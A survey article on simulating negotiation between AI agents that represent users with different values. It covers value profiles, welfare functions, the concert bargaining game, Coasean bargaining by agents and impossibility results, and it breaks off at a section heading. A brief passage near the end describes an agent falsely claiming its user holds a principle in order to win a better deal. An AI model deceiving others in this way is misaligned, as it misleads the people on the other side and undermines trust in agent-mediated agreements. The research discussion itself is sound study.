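# Simulating negotiation and conflict between AI agents that serve users with different values

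## What these simulations are and how one is built

A simulation of negotiation between AI agents is a computer experiment in which several agents, each acting for a different person or holding a different set of values, have to bargain, share something scarce or settle a dispute. An agent is nearly always a large language model (a program trained to produce text) that can also take actions such as sending a message or booking a room. The person an agent acts for is called its principal or user. Researchers write down what each principal wants, let the agents interact under fixed rules, and measure what the group ends up with.

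Computer scientists studied systems of interacting agents for decades before language models existed, with programmers writing out each agent's beliefs, goals and plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents built on language models instead get most of their behaviour from training data and written instructions. A paragraph of prose is now enough to give an agent an outlook on life, though nobody can inspect exactly how the model interprets it.

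Developers usually judge an assistant by how well it serves its own user, which can miss poor results for the group. If ten users send ten assistants to the same calendar, each assistant may do its job well, yet the users may still fare worse than if one assistant had planned for everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave the same requests either to separate agents or to one agent serving all users, and the separate agents produced worse group outcomes in all four of its settings. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well, so the system has to be assessed as a whole.

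Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They expect misunderstandings between agents with a common goal to decrease as models improve, but think more capable agents may bring worse outcomes when their goals differ.

### The parts of a simulation

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, supply a compact notation for group decisions. There are n participants. Participant i has a type θᵢ, which stands for that person's preferences over the possible outcomes, and a behaviour πᵢ, which turns the current state of the discussion into the next statement or action. A mechanism τ takes everybody's actions and produces the next state. After a fixed number of steps the final state is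 the outcome ω, and a payoff function gᵢ(ω, θᵢ) gives its worth to participant i. A designer who cares about the average participant will look for the mechanism that makes

G(ω, θ) = (1/n) Σ gᵢ(ω, θᵢ)

as large as possible in expectation.

The participants correspond to principals. A value profile is meant to capture the type θᵢ. It describes what an agent or person cares about and how much, and the researcher uses it to set the agent's behaviour. Keeping θ separate from π is useful because an agent can have an accurate description of its user's wishes and still act on them badly.

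The environment is the world in which the agents act, including whatever is scarce in it. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a village of 25 agents and three factories. Each agent must consume about one unit of resources a day or drop out, and starts with enough for roughly a week. A factory with n workers runs at a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity, and the three capacities add up to 25 units. If the agents spread themselves evenly, the factories run at about two thirds of capacity and produce about 17 units a day, while the agents need about 25. This shortage exists before any agent acts generously or greedily, so a reader of the results has to separate its effects from those of the agents' behavior.

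The protocol sets who may speak or act, when, and what counts as agreement. In the village simulated by Zhang and colleagues, each agent surveys its surroundings every morning, exchanges messages with neighbours, picks its actions and writes a summary for its memory, which reaches back three days. It can take up work, explore, create a new resident, give resources away, propose a merger of factories, attack a neighbour or do nothing. An attack is more likely to succeed the greater the attacker's advantage in resources (the probability is one half when the two are equal), and the loser disappears from the village. Without the attack action, agents could not kill each other, whatever their values.

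Rules about communication matter as much. Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all users, with a peer-to-peer team, in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. They also ran a silent team, whose agents cannot message one another directly. The coordinator serves as a control. If it also does badly, the cause may be scarcity or a hard task.

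A simulation also needs a rule for deciding when agents have agreed, because agents negotiating in ordinary language rarely mark agreement formally. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), an LLM judge (a language model used to score or classify what other models did) reads the latest exchange and decides whether both agents have consented to the same plan. Its instructions let it find agreement while minor details remain open, so a stricter judge would find fewer agreements in the same transcripts.

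The last part of a simulation is its measure of success. Zhang and colleagues divide each day's population by the starting population and average the results over the run, so a village that never loses or gains anyone scores 1. Paliskara and colleagues report results as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. In their clinic setting, a booking for an urgent patient counts only if the routine patient who lost a slot also gets a new one. Any such measure contains a welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a group, for example by the members' total welfare or by the welfare of the worst-off member.

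### Schwartz's ten values

Researchers who want value profiles most often turn to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values by the goal that each expresses.

| Broad group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Choosing, creating and exploring for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
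| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
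| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The values are arranged in a circle, with compatible values such as conformity and tradition next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Schwartz (2022) gives power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as conflicts that people experience almost everywhere. An experimenter who wants two agents to disagree can therefore give them values from opposite sides of the circle and have a theoretical reason to expect that they will.

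Researchers measure the values in the theory with a questionnaire. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a version with 57 items and a finer list of 19 values. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to themselves. The score for each value is the average of its items minus the respondent's average across all items. Somebody with an overall average of 4.5 who averages 5.5 on benevolence and 3 on power gets scores of +1 and −1.5. The subtraction matters because some people agree with nearly everything, and a profile should record priorities.

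*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites evidence from 82 countries in support of the theory. Individuals differ substantially in which values they prioritize, but most societies have similar average rankings. Agents built from national averages would probably have little to disagree about, which is a reason to base them on individuals instead.

One alternative to Schwartz's values is *ExpertIVS* (2026), which starts from answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, and has 14 language-model "experts" each summarise one part of a respondent's answers in prose. Whatever the source, general values don't determine particular choices. A score for security or hedonism, for example, doesn't determine how much a Tuesday departure is worth to someone. In most simulations, the language model supplies these specific preferences by itself.

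### Ways of giving an agent values

The easiest method is a persona, a short text in the model's instructions that describes the character or outlook it should adopt. Zhang and colleagues used twenty personas, one to strengthen and one to suppress each of the ten values. The one that strengthens power begins, "You value power and control over resources, people, and outcomes." To check the effect, they gave the models the Schwartz questionnaire. GPT-4o scored 3.19 on power without a persona, 5.97 with the strengthening one and 1.11 with the suppressing one. On benevolence it already scored 5.48 without a persona, so the strengthening one could add little (5.93), while the suppressing one lowered the score to 1.21.

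The personas clearly work on the questionnaire, but they put the agents at the ends of the scale, where few people with mixed priorities would score. According to the circle, changing one value should move its neighbours in the same direction and its opposites in the other. Only about half of the related values moved as expected, close to what chance would give, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of structural stability. The personas may also not hold through a long interaction.

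Some personas do not come from a theory of values. The 25 pairs of opposed personas in *Learning to Negotiate* include some told to put speed above everything or to maximise personal gain. These personas are good at producing disagreement, but they are not based on real people.

A persona can instead describe a real person whose values have been measured. Poole and Jahanbakhsh surveyed 959 Americans, kept 152 very different profiles and asked models for advice on dilemmas. For each dilemma, they multiplied the user's score on each value by that value's relevance (0, ½ or 1). The prompt named only the two values with the highest products and any relevant values that the user ranks low. It beat both a prompt with the full profile and one with age, gender, politics and ethnicity, so more description is apparently not always better. But the test covered only the values expressed in advice, and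 an agent that expresses its user's values may still bargain differently from the user.

Another method is to put examples of a person's own answers in the prompt. The agents in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) receive a demographic description, followed by questions the person has already answered and their answers. Examples give more detail than a label, but the model still has to guess the reasons behind the answers, so it may answer new kinds of questions wrongly. A language model can also condense the examples into a short description. According to *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), such descriptions keep at least 70% of the usable information in the examples and contain more of it than demographics do.

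Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected data, costs more than prompting but changes the model itself, so its effects last beyond the current session. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models on opinions and critiques that British participants had written in discussions of political questions, so that a model could stand in for one member of a group. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a small add-on for each value, using pairs of responses in which only one strongly expressed the value. They also tried activation steering, which adds a computed direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. Both techniques worked best when combined with the two-value prompt, and fine-tuning with that prompt performed best overall. However, a language model had written the paired responses, so the add-on for benevolence learned how a language model expresses benevolence. Training on real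 people's words avoids this problem but requires a lot of them, and it is still unclear how the agent will behave on topics the data doesn't cover.

Before language models, researchers commonly wrote values as a reward function, a formula for the number that a learning agent is trained to maximize. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), an agent's total reward is its own payoff from the game plus a term for its social preferences. The researcher knows exactly what such an agent is trained to pursue, but cannot be sure that the formula represents a given person's values, because someone has to choose a number for that person's concern for others.

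The most laborious method is to interview the user. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and put the transcripts in a model's prompt. When the model answered a standard social survey as each person, it matched 69.4% of that person's own answers, and 72.8% when the prompt also included other survey answers. It matched 60.4% when given only demographic facts and 59.7% when given a paragraph the person had written. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

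Another of their results matters more for bargaining. In economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the richer material did not help. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when the participants themselves played a second time. Fidelity, meaning how closely a simulated agent's choices match those of the person or group it represents, may therefore be good for opinions but poor for the decisions that determine a negotiation's outcome.

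Jarrett and colleagues say an agent represents someone well if, across the mechanisms in question, the group's outcomes have the same value as they would have had with the person present. The agent can therefore word things differently from the person, as long as this doesn't change the value of the outcomes. A small early error may matter a lot, because everyone else reacts to it.

### Interests, values and coordination

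Groups can have bad outcomes for different reasons. Two neighbours who both want the only parking space on Saturday have a conflict of interests, which they can settle by taking turns or by one paying the other. *Nature conservation versus climate protection* describes such goals as basically negotiable unless they rest on conflicting values.

Two siblings arranging their father's funeral have a conflict of values if one insists on a religious service and the other thinks it would betray a lifelong atheist. An offer of money would probably make things worse. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) defines a value-driven conflict as one in which the parties see their positions on an issue as incompatible and as guided by values. The values may still be compatible. For example, two people planning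 a city district can rank tradition and sustainability differently even though these values do not contradict each other. The same issue can therefore be a conflict of interests for one pair and a conflict of values for another, and a sentence in an agent's instructions may determine which one a simulation contains.

Two friends who want to meet at a station but wait at different entrances have only failed to coordinate, since neither gains from the other's mistake. Hammond and colleagues produced this kind of failure with two driving models, one trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

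Rules of this kind often become norms. A norm is a shared rule of acceptable behaviour, and people who break it face some response, such as a frown, a fine or exclusion. A person has their own values but shares norms with a group, and may obey a norm that serves none of those values.

A negotiation has gone wrong if its outcome is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse. Hammond and colleagues call such an outcome "conflict" when the parties' goals partly overlap and partly clash. By this definition, parties with opposed wishes who reach a Pareto-optimal bargain have avoided conflict.

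### Two agents plan a trip

Suppose agents A and B are planning a holiday for their users and must agree on price, date and location. The users want different things on every issue, and each divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they matter. A's user gives 60 points to price, 30 to date and 10 to location, while B's user gives them 10, 30 and 60. An agent earns all of its user's points for an issue if it gets its way, and half if the two agents meet halfway.

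| Agreement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split every issue | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A decides price, B decides location, split the date | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| A decides price and date, B decides location | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| A decides price, B decides location and date | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Splitting every issue evenly wastes points, because A gives up 30 on price so that B can gain 5, and B gives up 30 on location so that A can gain 5. Trading the two issues raises both users' scores from 50 to 75. Majer, Barth and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability*, call this structure integrative, meaning that interests are opposed but priorities differ, so a trade beats a compromise. If both users weighted the issues 60, 30 and 10, their scores would add up to 100 under every agreement and there would be nothing to gain by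 trading, a structure they call distributive.

The last three agreements in the table are all Pareto-optimal, but the users disagree about which is best. This is a bargaining problem, a situation with several Pareto-optimal agreements where the parties prefer different ones. Choosing the highest total doesn't settle it, because all three total 150. A's agent might argue for equal points, while B's agent might argue that the date should go to whoever has less holiday left. They would then have a normative disagreement, which means they disagree about which principle to use when choosing among agreements that benefit everyone.

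Suppose A's user refuses, on principle, to visit the country that B has in mind. Location is worth only 10 points to A, but A must win it or there is no trip. Even if A's agent concedes everything else, B can get no more than 40 points, which is less than B would get from splitting every issue. The highest possible total drops from 150 to 100. If B chooses the date and they settle the price slightly in B's favour, the two come out equal, with about 36 points each.

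The effect of a refusal depends on which issue it covers. If A's user had refused to move on price, the trade at 75 points each would still have been possible, because it already gave A the price it wanted. If both users refuse to move on the date, no agreement is possible. The researcher has to write a refusal in as a limit on what counts as an agreement, because a larger weight is not enough. Even with 90 points on location, A's agent would accept the forbidden country if the rest of the package seemed good enough.

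Experiments with people suggest that values can impede trades even when nobody refuses outright. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* reports two experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, in which a value motive made negotiators more averse to trade-offs and led them to offer more compromises. In the trip example, this would move the result from 75 points back towards 50. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs negotiate and found that joint outcomes were generally lower when the issue concerned values than when it concerned resources, though the pattern reversed after an exercise in affirming the other party.

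In a study of 253 negotiators, Schuster and colleagues tried to encourage a collaborative and curious frame of mind beforehand. This preparation led to more trade-offs among those bargaining over benefits and costs, but not among those bargaining over values. Without it, the people driven by values also rated the outcome lower than the others did when the objective result was the same. An agent that knows only the weights would get both kinds of user the 75-point trip and record the same success, although one of them may dislike it.

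## What bargaining theory predicts when agents disagree about fairness

Bargaining theory describes a negotiation by the agreements the parties could reach and what each of them gets if they reach none. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) sets out the usual notation, in which a bargaining problem is a pair (d, U). Each element of U is a list of n numbers, one for each participant, showing how much a possible agreement is worth to them. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) lists what each participant gets if the talks break down. The theory normally treats a coin toss between two agreements as an agreement too.

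The pair (d, U) does not determine which agreement the parties should choose. Economists have proposed several welfare functions for choosing one. In the table, V₁ and V₂ are the values of an agreement to parties 1 and 2.

| Welfare function | The agreement it selects |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The one with the highest V₁ + V₂ |
| Egalitarian | The one where the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ is as large as possible |
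| Nash | The one with the highest (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The one that gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained |

A sensible person could defend any of the four. All are impartial, meaning that swapping the parties' names changes nothing, and all select Pareto-optimal agreements.

### Two reasonable rules, no concert

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how such rules conflict. Two people, Ada and Ben, want to go to a concert together, and their agents must each book either Bach or Stravinsky. The first number in each cell is Ada's payoff and the second is Ben's.

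| | Ben's agent books Bach | Ben's agent books Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent books Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ada's agent books Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, which has a total of 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky because the lowest payoff there is 2, compared with Ben's 1 at Bach. The Nash rule selects a coin toss that both agents can see. If the coin picks Bach with probability p, Ada expects 2 + 2p and Ben expects 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = ½. A fair coin gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5, while either concert without a toss gives a product of 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the same toss because it gives each agent three quarters of their best result.

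If Ada's agent is utilitarian and Ben's is egalitarian, Ada's agent books Bach, Ben's agent books Stravinsky, and both users get nothing. If the rules are swapped, Ada's agent books Stravinsky for Ben's sake, Ben's agent books Bach because it gives the higher total, and both users again get nothing. The failure therefore isn't caused by selfishness. An agent that follows the coin does only a little better against a utilitarian one. They meet half the time, for an average payoff of (2, 0.5), which is worse for both users than always going to Bach.

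Agents that use the same rule can still disagree. Multiplying Ben's payoffs by three makes the concerts worth (4, 3) and (2, 6). This describes the same person in different units, but the utilitarian rule now selects Stravinsky, and the egalitarian rule selects a coin weighted to pick Bach four times in five, which gives each person 3.6 on average. Two utilitarian agents may therefore book different concerts if they measure Ben's wishes on different scales, and a value profile doesn't determine which scale is right. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the fair coin because neither depends on the units.

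The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also have drawbacks. Under the Nash rule, an improvement in the available options can leave one party worse off, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an option that nobody chooses can affect the choice between two others. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* also finds that neither rule is consistent with rationality when an arbitrator uses it to evaluate alternatives. In the concert game, for example, the Nash product ranks the two concerts as equally good but ranks a coin toss between them above both.

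### Where this game belongs

Stastny and colleagues classify games by how hard it is to agree on what cooperation means. An equilibrium is a set of behaviours in which no player gains by changing only their own. A coordination problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players miss all of them if each aims at a different one. In a pure coordination problem, the players don't care which one they reach, as when two people want to go to a concert together and like both available concerts equally. In a bargaining problem, the players prefer different equilibria.

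Some bargaining problems are symmetric, meaning that whenever the payoffs (a, b) are possible, so are (b, a). If the concerts were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a shared fair coin would give each person 2.5 on average, which would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Asymmetric problems have no such natural answer. Welfare functions can still rule out bad outcomes. For example, no impartial welfare function ranks an equilibrium worth (1, 11) above one worth (15, 10). But several candidates may remain, which makes normative disagreement possible.

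Most earlier research on cooperation among learning agents used social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation is difficult in these games because players are tempted to betray each other, even though everyone can see which outcome is cooperative. In the concert game, no player is tempted to cause a mismatch.

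A norm, in their formal definition, is a list

N = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, p₁, p₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ).

Πᵢᴺ contains the behaviours that comply with the norm for player i. The rule pᵢ takes everything player i has observed so far and returns "true" if somebody has broken the norm. The player follows a behaviour from Πᵢᴺ until the rule returns "true", then switches to a punishment from Πᵢᵖ. In the repeated concert game, one norm is "always book Bach", where the punishment is to keep booking Bach. Another is "always book Stravinsky", and an agent that follows it looks exactly like one that is violating the first norm.

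### Agents that meet after separate training

To test whether learning agents have this problem, Stastny and colleagues trained them with two methods. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent adjusts its behaviour based partly on how the adjustment will change what the other agent learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the researcher chooses a welfare function, and the agent learns one behaviour that maximises it and another that minimises the other player's reward. The agent uses the first to cooperate until it detects a defection, then uses the second to punish for a while.

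They used four environments. The first two were repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the concert game. In the third, the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. The fourth is an asymmetric variant in which both agents must step on a "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take a "Disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if the agents always collect Cooperation coins, but under a rule based on equality, the less favoured agent may sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

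Stastny and colleagues compared agents that learned together with agents that learned apart and then met. The second case resembles two companies that each build a negotiator without consulting the other. Complete failure scored 0, and any outcome that was optimal under at least one of the welfare functions in use scored 1, so agents lost nothing for preferring one of those functions to another. In the two social dilemmas, agents that had learned apart still usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they scored slightly lower than agents that had learned together when they had the same welfare function, and much lower when they had different ones.

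The clearest results for tit-for-tat agents come from the asymmetric Coin Game. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, and two inequality-averse agents, which value the total reward minus a penalty for unequal rewards, scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 with one assignment of roles but 0.92 with the other, so agents with different principles don't always clash. A utilitarian agent in the favoured role probably treats the other agent as cheating when it occasionally takes a Disagreement coin. With the roles reversed, the utilitarian agent never takes such a coin, so the other agent has no reason to punish it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing moves that served an impartial welfare function.

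The evidence from LOLA is weaker in this game. Nearly all LOLA agents ended up close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if they ended up slightly nearer to the utilitarian outcome, so there was little difference between the groups to test. All the agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which negotiators seldom do.

### The price of flexibility

A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving a tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent starts with one function and draws again from its set if the other player's moves fit a different one. It punishes only moves that it still classes as defection after this check. If two agents accept the same two welfare functions and both draw at random after every mismatch, they will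 need two draws each on average to match.

In the repeated concert game, the agents then failed to coordinate only if their two sets of rules did not overlap. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the mixed pair had scored 0.12. It scored 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent was adaptive, 0.69 when only the inequality-averse agent was, and 0.91 when both were.

However, a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. The next table applies this to the concert game, leaving out the few rounds that agents lose before they settle. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, so their entry is the average of the two outcomes.

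| | Ben's agent accepts either concert | Ben's agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent accepts either concert | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Ada's agent insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ada and Ben each want a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible and a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. Game theorists call this structure Chicken. Stastny and colleagues argue that fear of failure gives principals a reason to allow rules besides their favourite, but this holds only if the other side might be stubborn. There is also an equilibrium in which each user picks a flexible agent with probability two thirds. On average, one pair in nine then gets nothing because both agents are stubborn.

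Stastny and colleagues give a general argument that better design cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose "always Stravinsky" is an equilibrium. Ada's agent then cannot get more than 2 per round against an agent that follows this norm, because otherwise Ada's agent would gain by departing from it. By the same reasoning, Ben's agent can get at most 1 against "always Bach". A policy that exceeds these limits against opponents with different norms is not part of an equilibrium, so some agent can exploit it. The limits apply even if the agents can exchange messages first.

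### Paying for side effects

If the payoffs in the concert game were sums of money, the agents could book Bach and have Ada pay Ben 1.5, leaving each of them with 2.5. Both would do better than with Stravinsky, and the four rules in the first table would no longer conflict.

Much of the optimism about personal agents depends on payments of this kind. Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining took little time or money. Such deals are rare because the people affected can't easily find each other, state their terms or enforce the result. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to make all three steps very easy. A delivery truck's agent would see that entering your street costs more because your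 child has asthma, and would either pay you and your neighbours or take another route. A property developer's agent would look for the price at which every homeowner nearby accepts a new building, and the project would go ahead only if it was worth that much.

The British research funder ARIA (2026) bases a programme on a similar expectation, that agents will mobilise, negotiate and verify cheaply on people's behalf. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree that agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but add that they can congest markets and obscure prices, and leave open the net effect on welfare.

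Before agents can bargain over payments, someone must have either a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier accepts that the choice of starting right affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because they need cash now. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. In the formal notation, the starting right is part of the disagreement point d, which several of the welfare functions depend on.

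*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game in which two language-model agents use up coloured chips to cross a board. Each earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. On the asymmetric boards, one agent can finish alone with 70 points, while the other gets 0 unless it obtains a chip from the first. Together they can reach 140, and two ways of splitting that total have a claim to be fair. An equal split gives each agent 70, which leaves the stronger agent no reason to help. The Nash rule measures gains from the scores the agents would get without a deal (70 and 0), so it gives the stronger agent 105 and the weaker agent 35, which they could reach by trading eight of the weaker agent's chips for one of the stronger agent's.

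The six models that Wyse and colleagues tested did poorly on these boards. Letting the agents first negotiate a contract that the game then enforced could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. This supports Krier's view that cheap enforcement matters, though each contract bound only two parties.

Bargaining among more parties raises a different difficulty. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce spending on the products of all other firms. It finds that giving each worker an agent to bargain with the employer reduces excessive automation but does not end it, because their bargaining does not cover the other firms' losses. A deal among all the firms is also difficult, because a firm that stays out still benefits from the restraint of those that sign, and cheap talk does not change that incentive.

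### What the other side doesn't know

In Krier's example, a developer needs to know the lowest price each homeowner would accept, but homeowners have a reason to exaggerate. To discourage this, Krier suggests a bargaining club whose members enter their minimums privately. Software turns the numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. A member whose number cannot affect the price then gains nothing by exaggerating and risks losing the deal. But if the highest minimum sets the price, a member who expects to have the highest minimum can raise the price by exaggerating.

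A theorem from 1983 shows that the difficulty goes beyond this particular club. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them and knows only a range of possible values for the other. The two ranges overlap, every value within them is possible, and the two values are independent. Under these conditions no bargaining procedure can have all of the following properties:

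- Honesty is each party's best strategy if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside adds money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

One way to see why is to imagine a broker who asks the buyer and seller for their valuations. The broker can keep the buyer honest by charging the price the seller reported, since the buyer's report then cannot change what the buyer pays. It can keep the seller honest in the same way, by paying the seller the amount the buyer reported. But the broker then pays out more than it collects on each trade, and someone has to cover the difference.

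When both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100, the best possible procedure completes a trade only if the buyer values the object at least £25 more than the seller does. Simultaneous bids can achieve this. Each side names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at £50 asks for about £58 and a buyer who values it at £70 offers £55, so they miss a deal worth £20 between them. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. Agents that made a million new negotiations possible could lose that share of the gains and still leave people far better off than if nobody had negotiated.

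Faster or longer talks cannot recover the loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both sides confidentially report their valuations to a broker, who plays the game for them. If either side could gain by lying to the broker, the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. A personal agent is much like this broker. Even if it never lies, its user may have reason to mislead it about how much they would pay.

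The theorem does not cover every case. For example, if the seller's valuation can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that a price set from outside removes the impossibility for a single object if we count only the trades that both sides would accept at that price. They prove that the impossibility returns with several units or several kinds of goods, which is a problem for agents that bargain over packages. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies the theorem to negotiations over renovating buildings and concludes that researchers should ask which property to give up and what would be lost by doing so.

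One option is to give up privacy and show each agent the other's figures. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, each bargaining against a copy of itself over one good. They compared agents that knew only whether a profitable price existed with agents that knew both valuations. With up to four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93%. But among those agreements, a measure of balance based on the Nash product, where 1 is an even split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. These scores correspond to splits of about 70–30 and 94–6. With six messages, full disclosure improved the combined result for seven models and worsened it for three, including GPT-5.1.

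In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, disclosure could even prevent trade. Sellers set their prices further above their costs, buyers from nearly all models offered less, and Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from about 95% to 64%. The theorem assumes that agents play equilibrium strategies, and in it deals fail because of secrecy. These agents missed deals even when both sides' limits were disclosed, probably because knowing the other side's limit encouraged them to push towards it.

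### Things people won't sell

All of this assumes that some payment would make up for any loss, but people deny this for some values. *Omission and Compromise* describes a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and trades. Such a value need not be religious. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, report that people typically resist giving up sacred values for material benefits. They add that this is hard to study because researchers usually cannot carry out the choices in a laboratory.

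Offering money may make a dispute over sacred values worse. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a brain-imaging study of supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba, cites behavioural data in which material incentives had less influence when sacred values were at stake. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off committed adversaries could backfire. These are extreme groups, and a homeowner who objects to a building beside a cemetery may be more open to an offer. Still, an agent that automatically puts a price on everything could offend people in its user's name.

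Krier admits that the system cannot price what is non-negotiable, but Krier's examples are catastrophic threats such as engineered pathogens, which the state would forbid. For community values such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would let agents switch from payments to equal votes. That avoids putting a price on these values, though a minority can still lose a vote on something it holds sacred. To deter holdouts, Krier would make people who repeatedly name absurd prices pay a fee or lose voting weight, but this rule would treat a sincere believer in the same way as someone bluffing for a bigger payment.

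Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace this limitation to the way economists describe people. A preference ordering shows that someone ranks one thing above another but not why, so an addiction, a passing fashion and a moral conviction can all look alike. They still see a role for bargaining by agents and propose, among other things, an intermediary that negotiates for thousands of consumers and pays suppliers according to how much they contribute to those consumers' lives, judged by the consumers' own values. For negotiation, they suggest that agents commit to stated values and test agreements by whether each party could justify them to the others. In the concert game, Ada's and Ben's agents could then argue about totals and equality before booking anything.

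However, an agent can gain by misstating its user's values. If Ada refuses on principle to listen to Stravinsky, Bach is the only agreement left and Ada gets 4, the best result in the game. Her agent would get her the same 4 by falsely claiming that principle, if Ben's agent believed it. Edelman and colleagues list protection against false claims of principle among the open research questions.

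## Negotiation experiments with agents given opposed values

Agents that report their users' values honestly can settle a dispute without bargaining, by pooling the reports and calculating which compromise suits the group best. In *ELVIRA*, Mosca and Such (2021) designed agents that do this for group photos on social networks. The people in a photo often disagree about who should see it. Usually whoever uploads it decides, and the others can do little except untag themselves afterwards.

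### Agents that decide who sees a photo

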